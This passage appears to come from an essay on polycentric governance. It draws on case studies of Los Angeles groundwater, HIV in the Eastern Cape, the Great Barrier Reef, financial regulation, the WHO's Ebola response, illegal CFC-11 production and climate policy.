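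Most large producers opposed a cut of two-thirds. After three years of negotiation, 46 of them signed an interim agreement to cut their pumping by 25%. Blomquist and Ostrom's *Institutional Capacity and the Resolution of a Commons Dilemma* (1985) explains how the agreement removed pumpers' fear of being the only ones to cut back. It bound nobody until 80% had signed, so a pumper could sign without the risk that neighbors would take the water it saved. This made the pumpers' situation much more like an assurance game. Pumpers who could not easily switch to imported water could also buy extra pumping rights from those who could.

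The court appointed a state agency as "watermaster" to record how much each producer pumped and check that the signers followed the agreement. In the first year, the water table rose by 5 to 10 feet in most of the basin. One large producer, the city of Hawthorne, refused to sign and pumped more than before. In 1961 the court turned the agreement into a final judgment that gave 99 parties fixed rights. Hawthorne appealed and lost.

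The other important new body was a replenishment district, which voters and officials set up in 1959 to cover West Basin and its inland neighbor, Central Basin. The district taxed every acre-foot pumped and used the money to buy water to put back underground. Some of this water went into a line of wells along the coast, forming an underground ridge of fresh water that held back the sea. The association had relied on unanimous consent, but the district could decide by majority vote, and people could leave it only by moving away.

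### How much the pumpers owed to the state

People disagree about whether this was a success for self-government. The Water Replenishment District's own history, *Protecting Our Groundwater*, cites William Blomquist's 1992 book *Dividing the Waters*, which credits the pumpers' voluntary actions rather than state intervention. The pumpers designed most of the arrangement and rejected the limit that the state's experts recommended. But the state provided the court, the referee, the watermaster and the law that made the replenishment district possible. It also gave $750,000 for the first experimental mile of the barrier. State officials later made clear that they would manage such basins themselves if local people failed to do so efficiently.

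The years between the interim agreement and the final judgment help separate the agreement's effect from the court's. From 1955 to 1961, the signers together pumped less than 60,000 acre-feet a year, while the total for the basin was between 64,000 and 67,000. After the judgment, the total also fell below 60,000. The agreement therefore achieved most of the reduction, and the court dealt with the few who had not signed. However, even the signers had negotiated under pressure from a lawsuit, and they could sue each other for breaking the agreement.

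Courts have played the same role elsewhere in the state. According to the Water Education Foundation (2020), courts have settled pumping rights in 31 Californian basins and can compel unwilling users to limit their pumping. West Basin is good evidence that people can solve a problem that nobody owns, but it does little to show that they can do so without an authority that everyone must obey.

Pumping less was also unusually easy, because imported water could replace groundwater. Communities near the coast voted in 1947 to form a district that could buy water from the Colorado River, and deliveries began in 1949. Between 1945 and 1963, pumping fell by about a fifth, from 75,500 acre-feet a year to 59,000, while total water use in the area doubled from about 126,000 acre-feet to 255,000. Nobody had to go without water. A threat whose cause has no affordable substitute would be a much harder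 test of polycentric governance.

The pumpers never agreed to limit their pumping to the basin's natural supply. Their rights under the judgment added up to 64,000 acre-feet, more than twice the referee's figure, and they deliberately kept the court from defining a safe yield. Ostrom thought they were relying too heavily on the barriers. She calculated that the replenishment district could pay pumpers in the two basins about $3 million a year to leave 150,000 acre-feet in the ground, $1.3 million a year less than the barrier program cost. The pumpers had little reason to prefer this, because property taxes paid for much of the barriers. She expected groundwater to cost them about $22 an acre-foot and imported water $30.

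Twenty years later, Blomquist and Ostrom gave a more favorable account. They analyzed about 55 years of records and concluded that pumping had fallen to the safe yield and that salt water had not further damaged the basin's water quality. The two accounts may rest on different definitions of safe yield, since replenishing the groundwater raises the amount that people can safely pump.

Central Basin's pumpers learned from their neighbors in West Basin, which is broadly consistent with Ostrom's later theory. West Basin's pumpers took about ten years to get from their lawsuit to an interim agreement, while Central Basin's took nine months. The two associations employed the same executive secretary, who applied what he had learned in West Basin to Central Basin. To reach an agreement that quickly with everyone's consent, the new district accepted a smaller cut in pumping than it had planned.

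### HIV in the Eastern Cape

Pumpers in West Basin knew which court to go to and which agency measured their wells, but people seeking action on HIV in South Africa's Eastern Cape province often had no clear point of contact. For *The perils of polycentric governance of infectious disease in South Africa*, Lieberman (2011) surveyed local councilors and conducted interviews in four municipalities there. He found many bodies working on the same problems in the same places, along with gaps in accountability and obstacles to delivering services.

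Lieberman, in *How should infectious disease be governed to promote efficacy and accountability?*, reported that most South Africans thought HIV was mainly the national government's responsibility, although provincial governments led on health. Foreign donors and charities did much of the work, but fewer than 20% of residents of the Eastern Cape considered them appropriate authorities. If voters blame the wrong body for a bad clinic, they put no pressure on the body responsible for it.

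Some areas had both municipal and provincial clinics, which duplicated some services and quarreled over money because the provincial clinics were generally better funded. Municipalities depended on grants from higher levels of government, which made it hard to hire permanent staff. Charity workers complained about the time they spent writing reports for donors such as PEPFAR, the American government's AIDS program.

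Lieberman objected to the common advice that such bodies should coordinate. He argued that coordination is something a policy has to achieve, and that politicians seeking votes or organizations seeking funds are unlikely to manage it without strong incentives and enforceable sanctions. The West Basin case supports this point, since a court could enforce what the pumpers agreed.

A defender of polycentric governance could reply that the Eastern Cape was merely fragmented. That may be a fair description of the duplicate clinics, but if "polycentric" applies only to systems that coordinate well, no failure can count against the theory. Baldwin and colleagues noted that scholars disagree about whether effective coordination is part of the definition or a question for research. Vincent Ostrom's wording helps a little, because it requires governments to take each other into account but not to succeed.

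Official denial is a more obvious explanation for South Africa's slow national response to AIDS than the divided authority described in the Eastern Cape study. President Thabo Mbeki publicly questioned whether HIV causes AIDS, and the government's denial held back large-scale treatment until 2008. Activists campaigned against this policy for years, and in 2002 the Constitutional Court ordered the government to provide a drug that helps prevent mothers from passing the virus to their babies. Treatment expanded after the government changed its position, and by 2011 mortality had fallen by about 16%.

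Treatment sped up after 2008 even though the same provinces, municipalities and donors were still at work, which suggests that divided authority was not the main cause of the delay. Power was also less divided than it looked. In *Promises Unmet*, Murray and Simeon (2009) described South Africa as having the hallmarks of a federation, "albeit a highly centralized one," so the president's views could do damage across the whole country. Denial is the better explanation for the national delay, though divided authority explains some of the trouble in local clinics. Lieberman documented that trouble largely through interviews and surveys, including a national survey in 2009. His study did not compare the Eastern Cape with a province under simpler management, so it can't show how much better a single authority would have done. He wrote that the research raised more questions than it answered.

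The case also fits poorly with the single-owner assumption. South Africa's response had an owner, a leader most citizens wanted, who for years refused to accept the cause of the disease that scientists had identified. Independent courts and campaigners had to force a change. A strong center was still valuable once it accepted the science. *Norm diffusion and health system strengthening* concludes that national leaders were the main force behind the more successful health partnerships that followed.

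HIV reveals little about mutual restraint, because the main task was to provide treatment and services.

### The Great Barrier Reef

Australia created a marine park on the Great Barrier Reef in 1975, and the system for governing the reef region, which is about as large as Italy, grew around the park for more than three decades. Morrison described the region's governance in 2011 as "state-of-the-art" because it covered threats from the sea, the land and the wider world. The Australian government managed the marine park, while other bodies at several levels dealt with matters such as coastal development and pollution from farms.

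Morrison (2017), in *Evolving polycentric governance of the Great Barrier Reef*, found that the system became well established between 1975 and 2011, but that at least ten types of change had affected it from 2005 onward. Some of these encouraged drift, in which rules stay the same while conditions change. For instance, a limit on pollution from each farm protects a reef less as the number of farms grows. Other changes were deliberate and threatened to turn existing arrangements to new purposes. The many governing bodies remained in place throughout, so counting agencies and agreements would not have revealed the decline.

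Morrison (2017), in *Great Barrier Reef's safety net is becoming more complex but less effective*, wrote that a "tangled web of bureaucracy" made it harder to respond to coral bleaching. Bleaching happens when corals in overheated water expel the algae that feed them, and it can kill them. Scientists documented the bleaching thoroughly, but agreeing on a response and limiting the causes were much harder.

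Part of the difficulty may be that polycentric systems usually fill a gap by creating another committee. Morrison and Bodin, in *Building blocks of polycentric governance*, analyzed how patterns of coordination on the reef changed over time. New forums could help people specialize and involve more of them, but could also fragment the system's overall capacity to settle conflicts and adapt to new problems. A committee on farm pollution, for example, may become very good at its subject and still be unable to settle a dispute between farmers and the tourist industry.

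The state of the coral alone is not a fair measure of the system, because global warming is the main cause of mass bleaching and no authority on the Australian coast could have stopped it. A single reef agency would have faced the same heat. Morrison argues that the system became less able to do what was within its power, such as limiting other pressures on the coral. That ability is much harder to measure than bleaching.

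Mass bleaching hit the reef in 2016 and 2017, and again in 2020, 2022, 2024 and 2025. Australia's main response is the Reef 2050 Plan, a long-term program that the national and Queensland governments adopted in 2015. In June 2025, Vella, Dale and colleagues published what they called a first benchmark of how well the plan's governance was working, in *Health of the Governance System for Australia's Great Barrier Reef 2050 Plan*. It came ten years after the plan was adopted and half a century after the park was created. Without an earlier benchmark, it is hard to tell how far the decline that Morrison described has continued or reversed. People are likely to miss a slow loss of effectiveness when nobody has recorded the starting point.

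### When some centers are much stronger than others

The word "polycentric" can suggest a group of rough equals, and critics complain that it hides differences in power. These differences go beyond formal authority. An official who carries out a rule can enforce it strictly or hardly at all, and whoever defines a problem decides which solutions people consider. Mbeki had great power to define the problem, since treating HIV seems pointless to anyone who doubts that it causes AIDS.

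Even in West Basin, power was far from equal. Members of the water association paid dues and held votes in proportion to how much they pumped, so an oil company had far more votes than a farmer with one well. By 1963 only 77 of the original 310 enterprises were left, largely because water suppliers had merged and many farms had stopped pumping. The spread of the city probably explains much of this, but the farmers had little say in the new arrangements.

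Complexity can also favor people who have the time and money to master it. In *Institutional navigation for polycentric sustainability governance*, Lubell and Morrison compared two places with complex governance, the Great Barrier Reef and San Francisco Bay. People in San Francisco used the many forums to increase the common good and the region's ability to adapt, while those on the reef used them to protect their own interests. Having many centers therefore didn't determine the outcome in either place. *Enabling climate action* similarly warns that polycentric systems may entrench "fragmentation or elite capture" unless they have ways to balance power.

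Defenders of polycentric systems can answer that a single authority is easier to capture, because a powerful interest has only one body to win over. South Africa's activists could at least go to a court the president did not control. This advantage depends on the weaker parties having somewhere to appeal and the stronger ones having to accept the result. A small pumper in West Basin could rely on the watermaster's records and the court's judgment against a large one. In the Eastern Cape, a municipality that depended on the province for money had much less bargaining power.

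### When one body's solution is another's problem

A forum can solve its own problem by creating one for somebody else. Political scientists call this an institutional externality, by analogy with pollution. Baldwin and colleagues found only two studies in their sample that showed these effects to be common, one of them by Mewhirter and colleagues in 2018. But few of the studies were designed to test for harms of any kind, and a researcher who looks at one forum for two years is unlikely to see damage that appears later in another.

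In Los Angeles, when Central Basin pumped more, less water flowed underground into West Basin, so West Basin's pumpers could lose water even if they kept every promise to each other. The pumpers also preferred barriers, which left taxpayers throughout the much larger Metropolitan Water District, the region's supplier of imported water, paying about half of the $26 million in capital costs. Many of those taxpayers got no benefit from either basin.

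Extending the arrangement to everyone involved remedied the problem of the underground flow. The replenishment district took in both basins, and Long Beach sued upstream pumpers in the San Gabriel Valley to secure a guaranteed flow. A polycentric system can repair a spillover this way when the people it harms find out about it, can organize, and have a court or another body with authority over both sides. The pumpers met all these conditions, but the taxpayers barely knew they were paying. Ostrom observed that the taxes for the barriers were hidden in larger tax bills, and that the boards in charge of them were mostly well protected from voters.

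One study in the review, by Sandström and colleagues, found that polycentric governance dealt well with inconsistencies between higher and lower levels of government, but less well with problems that crossed boundaries between governments at the same level. A higher level can often settle a dispute among those below it, whereas governments at the same level have to persuade each other. Polycentric governance may therefore be less suited to threats that cross national borders.

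### Systems that slowly get worse

Advocates of polycentric governance count the freedom to experiment among its strengths, but that freedom also lets the centers adapt in the wrong direction. In a 2019 study summarized in a review by Baldwin and colleagues, Biddle and Baehler compared two water systems over several decades. They found that the attitudes and behavior of political elites could reshape institutions for better or worse. Rules that worked well under one generation of leaders may therefore fail under the next, even if nobody repeals them. In another historical study in the review, Mostert found that change was difficult where several groups had an interest in keeping things as they were.

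These findings don't show that centralized systems hold up any better. A national ministry can also drift, and one bad decision there affects the whole country at once, as it did in South Africa. A system's durability may depend on whether the people who see the results can change the rules. Barnett and Anderies compared two lobster fisheries in 2014 and found that the one in Maine could modify its rules based on experience. In Nova Scotia this feedback was weaker, and governance declined. The comparison involves only two fisheries, but it fits the design principle that people affected by rules should be able to help change them.

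Lobster fishers soon notice a poor catch, but a slow loss of effectiveness like the one on the reef may give no such clear signal. Regular measurement and a standing power to reopen old decisions can partly make up for this. In West Basin, the watermaster reported every year and the court kept the right to order further cuts. The Water Replenishment District's *California Water Service vs. City of Compton Amended Judgment* (2014) records that in December 2014 cities, water companies and the district itself returned to the same court to ask for changes to a judgment that was then 53 years old.

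## Finance, Ebola, ozone and climate: the record on large, slow threats

People usually call for a single authority when a threat is far larger than one basin or one reef. The four cases here differ in who was responsible. Before 2008, no American agency was responsible for the stability of the whole financial system. In 2014, the World Health Organization (WHO) was responsible for warning the world about epidemics. A treaty bans the gas CFC-11 but has no inspectors of its own. Several treaties cover the climate, but no authority can make a country cut its emissions.

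### American finance before 2008

At least half a dozen federal agencies supervised American banks and markets in the early 2000s, and every state had its own regulators. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, created by Congress, concluded in 2011 that the 2008 crisis was avoidable and found widespread failures in regulation.

Gaps between these agencies left the insurance group AIG poorly supervised. Its London unit sold credit default swaps, contracts in which the seller promises to pay if a bond or loan goes bad. By the end of 2007 AIG had insured about $79 billion of complex securities this way, many built from risky mortgages. Insurance Journal (2011), in its account of the Commission's final report, noted that deregulation had barred state regulators from overseeing these swaps, although they were much like insurance. AIG also owned a small savings bank, and had managed to select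 a weak federal regulator, the Office of Thrift Supervision, which normally dealt with such banks.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *After Prudential, Are There Any Systemically Important Nonbanks?*, neither Bear Stearns nor Lehman Brothers, both investment banks, was generally subject to effective regulation of the whole group, as opposed to its separate parts.

Several people noticed parts of the danger early. In 1998 Brooksley Born, who chaired the agency that regulates futures trading, asked whether privately traded derivatives such as swaps needed more oversight. The heads of the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission publicly opposed her, and Congress stopped her agency from going further. By about 2000, Edward Gramlich, a Federal Reserve governor, was worried about abusive mortgage lending. In July 2007 the bank Goldman Sachs demanded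 $1.8 billion in collateral from AIG because it believed the securities AIG had insured were losing value.

The agencies compared their views of AIG very late. According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, officials of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York met AIG's thrift supervisors in August 2008. The supervisors said they were "generally comfortable" with the company's access to cash, but the New York officials disagreed. On September 16 the Federal Reserve lent AIG $85 billion to keep it from collapsing, and the government's total commitment eventually reached about $180 billion.

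The lack of an owner explains part of this failure, because nobody had the job of asking what would happen to other firms if AIG couldn't pay. But American regulators could discuss the whole system in a working group that the president had set up after the stock market crash of 1987. Its members took each other into account, but in 1999 they agreed on the wrong recommendation, which was to leave most privately traded derivatives unregulated.

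Mortgage lending did have an owner, because a 1994 law gave the Federal Reserve power to write rules against unfair lending that would bind every mortgage lender. It didn't use that power broadly until July 2008, which the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission considered a pivotal failure. Some states had passed tougher lending laws of their own, but in 2004 the federal regulator of national banks weakened the states' efforts by ruling that those banks didn't have to obey these laws.

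### Northern Rock and Britain's single regulator

Britain had merged its financial supervisors into the Financial Services Authority, which oversaw almost every bank, insurer and investment firm in the country. If scattered supervision had been the main cause of the American failure, Britain should have done noticeably better.

Northern Rock was a mortgage bank that had grown quickly by borrowing from other financial firms. Ordinary savers' deposits supplied about 63% of its funds in 1997 and only 22% in 2006. The Authority last did a full risk assessment of the bank early in 2006 and planned the next one for three years later. In June 2007 it approved a new method of calculating risk that let Northern Rock hold less capital, and the bank then raised its dividend by 30%. The markets where the bank borrowed money froze on August 9. On September 14 savers began lining up outside its branches,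 in the first run on a British bank since 1866, and the government took the bank over in February 2008.

The Authority's own auditors and a committee of the House of Commons strongly criticized its supervision of Northern Rock. The Authority had the power to question how the bank funded itself, so a gap between agencies can't explain why it didn't.

Britain is an imperfect test of single ownership, however, because responsibility was divided. The Authority supervised individual firms, the Bank of England watched the stability of the system, and the Treasury controlled public money. The Bank warned in April 2007 about banks' growing dependence on this sort of borrowing, but it had no power over Northern Rock.

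Three of the American Commission's members, Keith Hennessey, Douglas Holtz-Eakin and Bill Thomas, argued in their dissent that American regulation could hardly explain the crisis on its own, because large firms had also failed in several European countries with quite different regulatory arrangements. Canada further complicates the comparison, because it had one national supervisor for banks but 13 provincial and territorial regulators for securities, and none of its major banks failed.

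The number of supervisors probably did less harm than a belief many officials shared, that selling loans on to investors made banks safer by spreading the risk. The International Monetary Fund, which was independent of the national regulators, said much the same in April 2006. This was a common-cause failure, so another supervisor with the same belief would have added little, and neither a merger nor a new committee would have corrected the belief.

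### A council of regulators

Congress created the Financial Stability Oversight Council in 2010, in response to the crisis, to give the financial system an owner without merging the agencies. Some people have proposed copying it for AI. The Congressional Research Service's *Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2025) describes the council's design. The Treasury secretary chairs it, and the other voting members are the heads of eight federal agencies and an independent insurance expert. Three of its five nonvoting members represent state regulators. A separate Office of Financial Research collects data for the council and can require financial companies to provide it.

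The council deals with noticing and pooling much more directly than with restraint. It can look for risks that cross agency boundaries, but it usually has to recommend that a member agency or Congress act on them. Its strongest power is to designate a nonbank financial company as important to the whole system, which puts the company under the Federal Reserve's supervision. Designation takes two-thirds of the voting members, or seven of the ten, including the Treasury secretary, who therefore has a veto.

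The council used this power on four companies, and all four eventually lost their designations. Dechert's *And Then There Was One* (2017) dates the designations of AIG and GE Capital to July 2013, Prudential to September 2013 and MetLife to December 2014. MetLife sued, and a federal judge threw out its designation in March 2016. The council itself released the other three, the last in October 2018.

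Some of this could be a success. A company that sells its riskiest businesses no longer needs special supervision, and GE Capital shrank a great deal before the council released it. But the council has designated no new companies since 2014, and it has used its formal power to recommend reforms to an agency only once in 15 years. It did so in 2012 out of concern about money market funds, which promise investors immediate access to their cash. The Securities and Exchange Commission changed its rules in 2014, but in March 2020 investors still rushed to withdraw from these funds, and the Federal Reserve had to support them, as it had in 2008. The council had identified the right danger and the responsible agency had acted, but the remedy was too weak.

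In *Audit of the Financial Stability Oversight Council’s Designation of Nonbank Financial Companies* (2026), CIGFO's inspectors general give a mixed picture of the council's routine work from December 2019 to July 2024. The committee in charge of designations never met, although its charter required it to meet every quarter. The council explained that it had identified no company to designate and that two other committees were meeting regularly to look for risks. The inspectors accepted that the council could still do its job and suggested changing the charter. That is reasonable if no company was dangerous, but a committee that meets only when there is a candidate relies on others to find one.

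The council's priorities also change with its chair. According to the Congressional Research Service, its focus on climate change as a financial risk has come and gone under the past three Treasury secretaries. Its guidance on designating companies has also shifted back and forth, and a proposal in the Federal Register (2026) would return to much of the 2019 approach. The council would try to address risky activities before singling out a company, and would designate one only if the expected benefits justified the costs. A threat would count only if it could inflict "severe damage on the broader U.S. economy," a higher bar than the 2023 guidance set. The council would also treat excessive regulation as a possible source of instability.

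In *Comment to FSOC*, Public Citizen, Americans for Financial Reform Education Fund and the Sierra Club objected that this would make dangerous firms harder to designate. The council was still working to finalize the guidance in July 2026, according to the U.S. Treasury (2026). It met again on September 29, heard that the financial system "remains resilient" and approved a $9.3 million budget for the next year, according to Newsroom America's *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience* (2026).

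The council is hard to judge by results, because nobody knows which crises it may have helped prevent. But its record suggests that a forum for exchanging information is easier to maintain than a power to restrain companies that can sue and lobby. A single systemic regulator would have faced the same lawsuits and changes of administration.

### Ebola and the World Health Organization

Unlike American finance, epidemics had a designated owner, the WHO. Under the International Health Regulations, which bind nearly every country, only its head can declare an international public health emergency. It was also supposed to collect reports from governments and coordinate the response.

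The West African Ebola epidemic began in a village in Guinea in December 2013. Health workers didn't recognize the disease for about three months, because its early symptoms are similar to those of malaria and cholera and nobody had recorded an Ebola outbreak in that region before. In mid-March 2014 Guinea's health ministry issued an alert about an unknown disease, and the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) sent a team. A laboratory in France identified Ebola within about a week, and the WHO announced the outbreak on March 23.

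Up to this point the system worked quite well, but MSF and the WHO disagreed about the scale of the outbreak. On March 31, MSF warned that the spread of cases across Guinea was unprecedented. The next day a WHO spokesman publicly disputed this and described the outbreak as still relatively small. On June 21, MSF said the epidemic was out of control. The WHO's director-general, Margaret Chan, declared an emergency on August 8, 130 days after MSF's first warning and 48 days after the second. Nearly 1,000 people had died by then. The epidemic eventually killed more than 11,000.

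Delay is harmful when cases grow exponentially. WHO researchers later estimated that cases in Liberia were doubling about every 24 days. At that rate, the weekly number of new patients would quadruple in 48 days. An earlier declaration might have brought money and staff while the number of patients was still manageable, though it would not have stopped transmission by itself.

In 2015, two independent reviews examined the WHO's delay in declaring Ebola an emergency. A panel appointed by the WHO and led by Barbara Stocking, the former head of Oxfam in Britain, found the delay unjustifiable and said the organization had neither the capacity nor the culture for a full emergency response. Another panel, convened by Harvard University and the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine, reached similar conclusions and called for a separate WHO outbreak center with protected funding.

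The WHO had reasons to hesitate. According to internal documents obtained by the Associated Press, senior officials discussed declaring an emergency in early June but worried that it would anger the affected governments and damage their economies. Guinea and Sierra Leone had played down the outbreak. Critics had also accused the WHO of overreacting when it declared an emergency over swine flu in 2009 and the disease turned out to be milder than feared. A sole owner bears all the blame for a false alarm, which gives it a motive to wait for more evidence. A charity such as MSF risks less by speaking out.

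But MSF couldn't replace the WHO. Although it had more experience with Ebola than any other organization, it had to turn patients away in Monrovia because it had no beds. It could raise an alarm but could not tell governments what to do or pay for thousands of health workers. In September it took the unusual step of asking countries to send military medical teams. The United Nations then created a new emergency mission for Ebola. The Stocking panel thought the UN should not do this again.

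Some countries also failed to show restraint, though this was a smaller failure. The WHO advised against general bans on travel and trade because they hinder the response and punish countries for reporting disease honestly. The Stocking panel found that nearly a quarter of the WHO's members imposed such measures anyway, and the WHO had no means of stopping them.

The WHO was a less unified owner than its legal role suggests. Member governments elect the heads of its regional offices, who are largely independent of headquarters, and most of its money came from donors who decided how it would be spent. Its failure to raise an early alarm over Ebola is therefore better evidence against relying on a weak owner than against relying on a strong one. It is also good evidence that a clear mandate doesn't guarantee an early alarm, and that outside observers can be right when the official monitor is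 wrong. Nigeria stopped its outbreak at 20 cases, largely by using staff and methods from its polio campaign to trace contacts.

### CFC-11, the banned gas that came back

CFC-11, a gas that manufacturers once used widely to make foam insulation, destroys the ozone in the upper atmosphere that protects people from ultraviolet light. Two chemists predicted the damage in 1974. In 1985 three scientists at the British Antarctic Survey reported a hole in the ozone layer, which they had found with ground instruments. An American satellite had recorded the same low readings, but its operators' software had marked them as probable errors, and the satellite team was still checking them. Having two independent ways of measuring ozone helped because the ground readings didn't pass through the satellite's error filter.

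Governments agreed the Montreal Protocol in 1987 and later tightened it. Rich countries had to end production of CFC-11 by 1996 and developing countries by 2010. Each government reports its own production, and by 2010 the reported figure was close to zero.

Scientists kept measuring the air, and in 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in *Nature* that atmospheric CFC-11 was falling only about half as fast as before 2012. If no one had been making the gas, emissions should have kept declining slowly as old foam and refrigerators leaked. Instead they had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or 25%. The measurements came mainly from US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration stations, and a separate international network had found the same slowdown. The pattern suggested that the new emissions came from eastern Asia.

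Matthew Rigby and colleagues traced the gas more precisely in *Nature* in 2019. When wind carries polluted air past a station, the concentration briefly jumps, and researchers can use a weather model to trace where the air has been. Measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan showed that annual emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 tonnes higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, with the increase coming mainly from around Shandong and Hebei provinces. This accounted for at least 40% to 60% of the global increase. The researchers couldn't locate the rest because too few stations were near enough to other possible sources.

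In July 2018 the Environmental Investigation Agency, a private campaign group, reported that foam makers at 18 companies in China had told its investigators they used CFC-11, which was cheaper than the legal alternatives.

None of these groups had any authority over the factories, but their findings had consequences under the treaty. China had promised to stop making CFC-11, and a fund under the treaty had agreed to pay it about $150 million to close its CFC plants. The other governments discussed the findings at their next meeting, in November 2018. China inspected foam makers, closed illegal plants and promised to build its own monitoring network.

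In 2021 Montzka and colleagues reported that global emissions had fallen from about 70,000 tonnes in 2018 to 52,000 in 2019, close to the level before the illegal production began. Sunyoung Park and colleagues, using the Korean and Japanese stations, found that emissions from eastern China had fallen back too.

The timing makes it very likely that exposure ended most of the illegal production, although the crackdown began before Rigby's results came out. The first published warning came five or six years after the increase began, and emissions fell only about a year later. But by 2020 the extra production had left between 90,000 and 725,000 tonnes of CFC-11 in foam and equipment, which will leak for decades and do further damage.

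This is the best large-scale example of what polycentric theory predicts. Many independent watchers reported a danger that did not appear in the official figures, and a shared rule set out how everyone should respond. The case was also unusually favorable, because one measurable gas caused the harm, affordable substitutes existed, and one government had power over most of the factories involved. Restraint is far less likely to succeed in a weakest-link task that depends on many governments whose interests conflict with it.

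### Ostrom's case against waiting for a climate treaty

Climate change lacks most of these advantages. Elinor Ostrom chose it as her main example of a global problem in 2010, a few months after a summit in Copenhagen failed to produce a binding treaty. She wrote that waiting for a treaty "maximizes the risk involved for everyone." An enforceable agreement would take a long time, greenhouse gases would accumulate in the meantime, and waiting gave people an excuse not to act. Even a signed treaty would depend on national policies, local officials and companies, so early local efforts would also build the experience needed to carry it out.

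Ostrom (2009) made an earlier version of this case for the World Bank in *A polycentric approach for coping with climate change*. She argued that citizens and firms were unlikely to trust a policy adopted only at the global level enough for it to work.

Taken literally, the argument is hard to dispute, because a city that can cut emissions cheaply now gains nothing by waiting for other countries to sign a treaty. The disagreement is over whether local efforts add up to enough, and whether they make a treaty more or less likely. Ostrom expected them to help. But local success can make governments feel they have done their part, much as a local fund drew contributions away from a global one in the experiment.

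Ostrom listed five weaknesses of the system that was emerging, and later experience has confirmed some of them more than others.

The first is leakage, in which a policy moves emissions instead of reducing them. If one region cuts its emissions by 10 million tonnes but this causes factories elsewhere to emit 3 million more, the net cut is 7 million. Ostrom feared that Europe's rules would push industry into countries with no rules, and that farmers displaced by a tree-planting project might clear a forest somewhere else. Leakage can also work through prices, since protecting one forest makes timber more valuable everywhere. In 2019, Helene Naegele and Aleksandar Zaklan found no sign that carbon trading had driven European manufacturing abroad, but the industries most at risk had received free permits. In 2026, the European Union began to put a carbon charge on some imports.

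Inconsistent policies are another weakness. A company that invents a cleaner process can sell it only where the rules favor it, and that market may be too small to cover the cost of the research. This problem has probably mattered less than Ostrom expected, at least for solar panels, which sell in nearly every country.

Poor certification has been a more serious problem. Companies could earn carbon credits by paying for projects that supposedly reduced emissions in poorer countries. Ostrom cited a review of 93 such projects, which found that most of the consultants who approved them lacked the necessary knowledge, were overworked and spent only a few hours on each case. In 2024 Benedict Probst and colleagues combined studies of more than 2,000 carbon credit projects and estimated that less than 16% of the credits represented real reductions.

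Some companies also exploited the credit system. Almost 30% of the credits in the market came from destroying HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas that is a by-product of making refrigerants. Manufacturers could earn almost twice as much from these credits as from the refrigerants themselves, and some appeared to be producing the gas mainly to destroy it. Europe stopped accepting these credits in 2013.

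Ostrom blamed bad certification and gaming on having many projects at many scales. But the main scheme in both examples was part of the Kyoto Protocol, a UN treaty, and had one central board. She accepted that some of these problems would also arise under a worldwide system.

The last weakness is free riding, for which she had the least convincing answer. Many governments and companies were increasing their emissions with no plan to stop. She called this "a major problem" and then discussed who ought to pay.

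### What trading schemes, states and cities achieved

Ostrom's evidence of progress was thin, as one would expect so early. She credited Europe's carbon trading with a 2% fall in carbon dioxide between 1990 and 2005, although trading began only in January 2005. Citing a Wikipedia article, she reported that London's congestion charge had cut carbon dioxide in the city by 20%. More than 1,000 American mayors had promised to reduce emissions, but their promises did not show that emissions had fallen.

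Better measurements now exist for carbon trading, in which a government caps total emissions and companies need a tradable permit for each tonne they emit. Patrick Bayer and Michaël Aklin compared European emissions with an estimate of what they would have been without the scheme, and found that it had prevented about 1.2 billion tonnes between 2008 and 2016, or 3.8% of the total, although permits were cheap for most of that time. In 2024 Niklas Döbbeling-Hildebrandt and colleagues combined 80 evaluations of 21 carbon taxes and trading schemes. At least 17 had reduced emissions, usually by 5% to 21%, or 4% to 15% after correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results.

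The Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative, a trading scheme among northeastern American states, is closer to what Ostrom had in mind, because the states created it without the federal government. Brian Murray and Peter Maniloff estimated in 2015 that emissions from the region's power plants would have been 24% higher without it. Harrison Fell and Maniloff later found that some emissions had shifted to neighboring states such as Pennsylvania, where power plants generated more. Much of the extra power came from natural gas, which is cleaner than coal, so this leakage canceled only part of the benefit. California aimed to bring its emissions back to their 1990 level by 2020 and did so four years early.

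The evidence on cities is weaker. Angel Hsu and colleagues examined more than 1,000 European cities that had made climate pledges and found about 60% on track to meet their 2020 targets. They had no comparison group of cities without pledges, and national policies and cleaner power grids would have lowered emissions in many of these cities anyway. Cities also measure their emissions poorly. In 2021, Kevin Gurney and colleagues compared 48 American cities' own figures with independent estimates and found that the cities had understated their emissions by 18% on average.

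The schemes with the best results had the force of law behind them. The Chicago Climate Exchange, a voluntary market that Ostrom also mentioned, stopped trading carbon credits at the end of 2010. Consistent with this, *Polycentric Climate Governance* (Kellner, Petrovics and Huitema, 2024), a review of 28 mostly empirical studies, found that national governments were important to the success of local action. They provide laws, money and courts that smaller bodies rely on. None of the 28 studies looked at the global scale, so this literature can't establish whether local efforts combine to have a global effect.

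### Whether it has added up

Global greenhouse gas emissions were equivalent to 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2025, about the same as in 2024, according to the UN Environment Programme's latest Emissions Gap Report, which Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) summarizes. Emissions grew by an average of 1.7% a year from 1990 to 2015 and 0.8% a year from 2016. If the earlier rate had continued, emissions in 2025 would have been roughly 5 billion tonnes higher.

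Climate policy deserves some credit for that difference, but nobody knows how much. The pandemic and slower growth in China also reduced emissions. The UN report, as excerpted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), concludes that climate policies have real effects and notes that solar and wind power have grown faster than even the most optimistic forecasts. Germany's subsidies in the 2000s and China's factories made solar panels much cheaper for everyone. This may be the strongest support for Ostrom's view that separate efforts can add up, although national governments did the most, and China's was pursuing an industrial advantage.

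The slowdown falls far short of what is needed. To keep peak warming to 1.7–1.8°C and return to 1.5°C by 2100, countries would have to cut emissions by 45% between 2025 and 2035. Their current pledges, if all kept, would cut emissions by 11–15%, a quarter to a third of the required amount. Al-Monitor's *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026) reports that the pledges put the world on course for 2.6°C of warming this century. Existing policies lead to 2.8°C.

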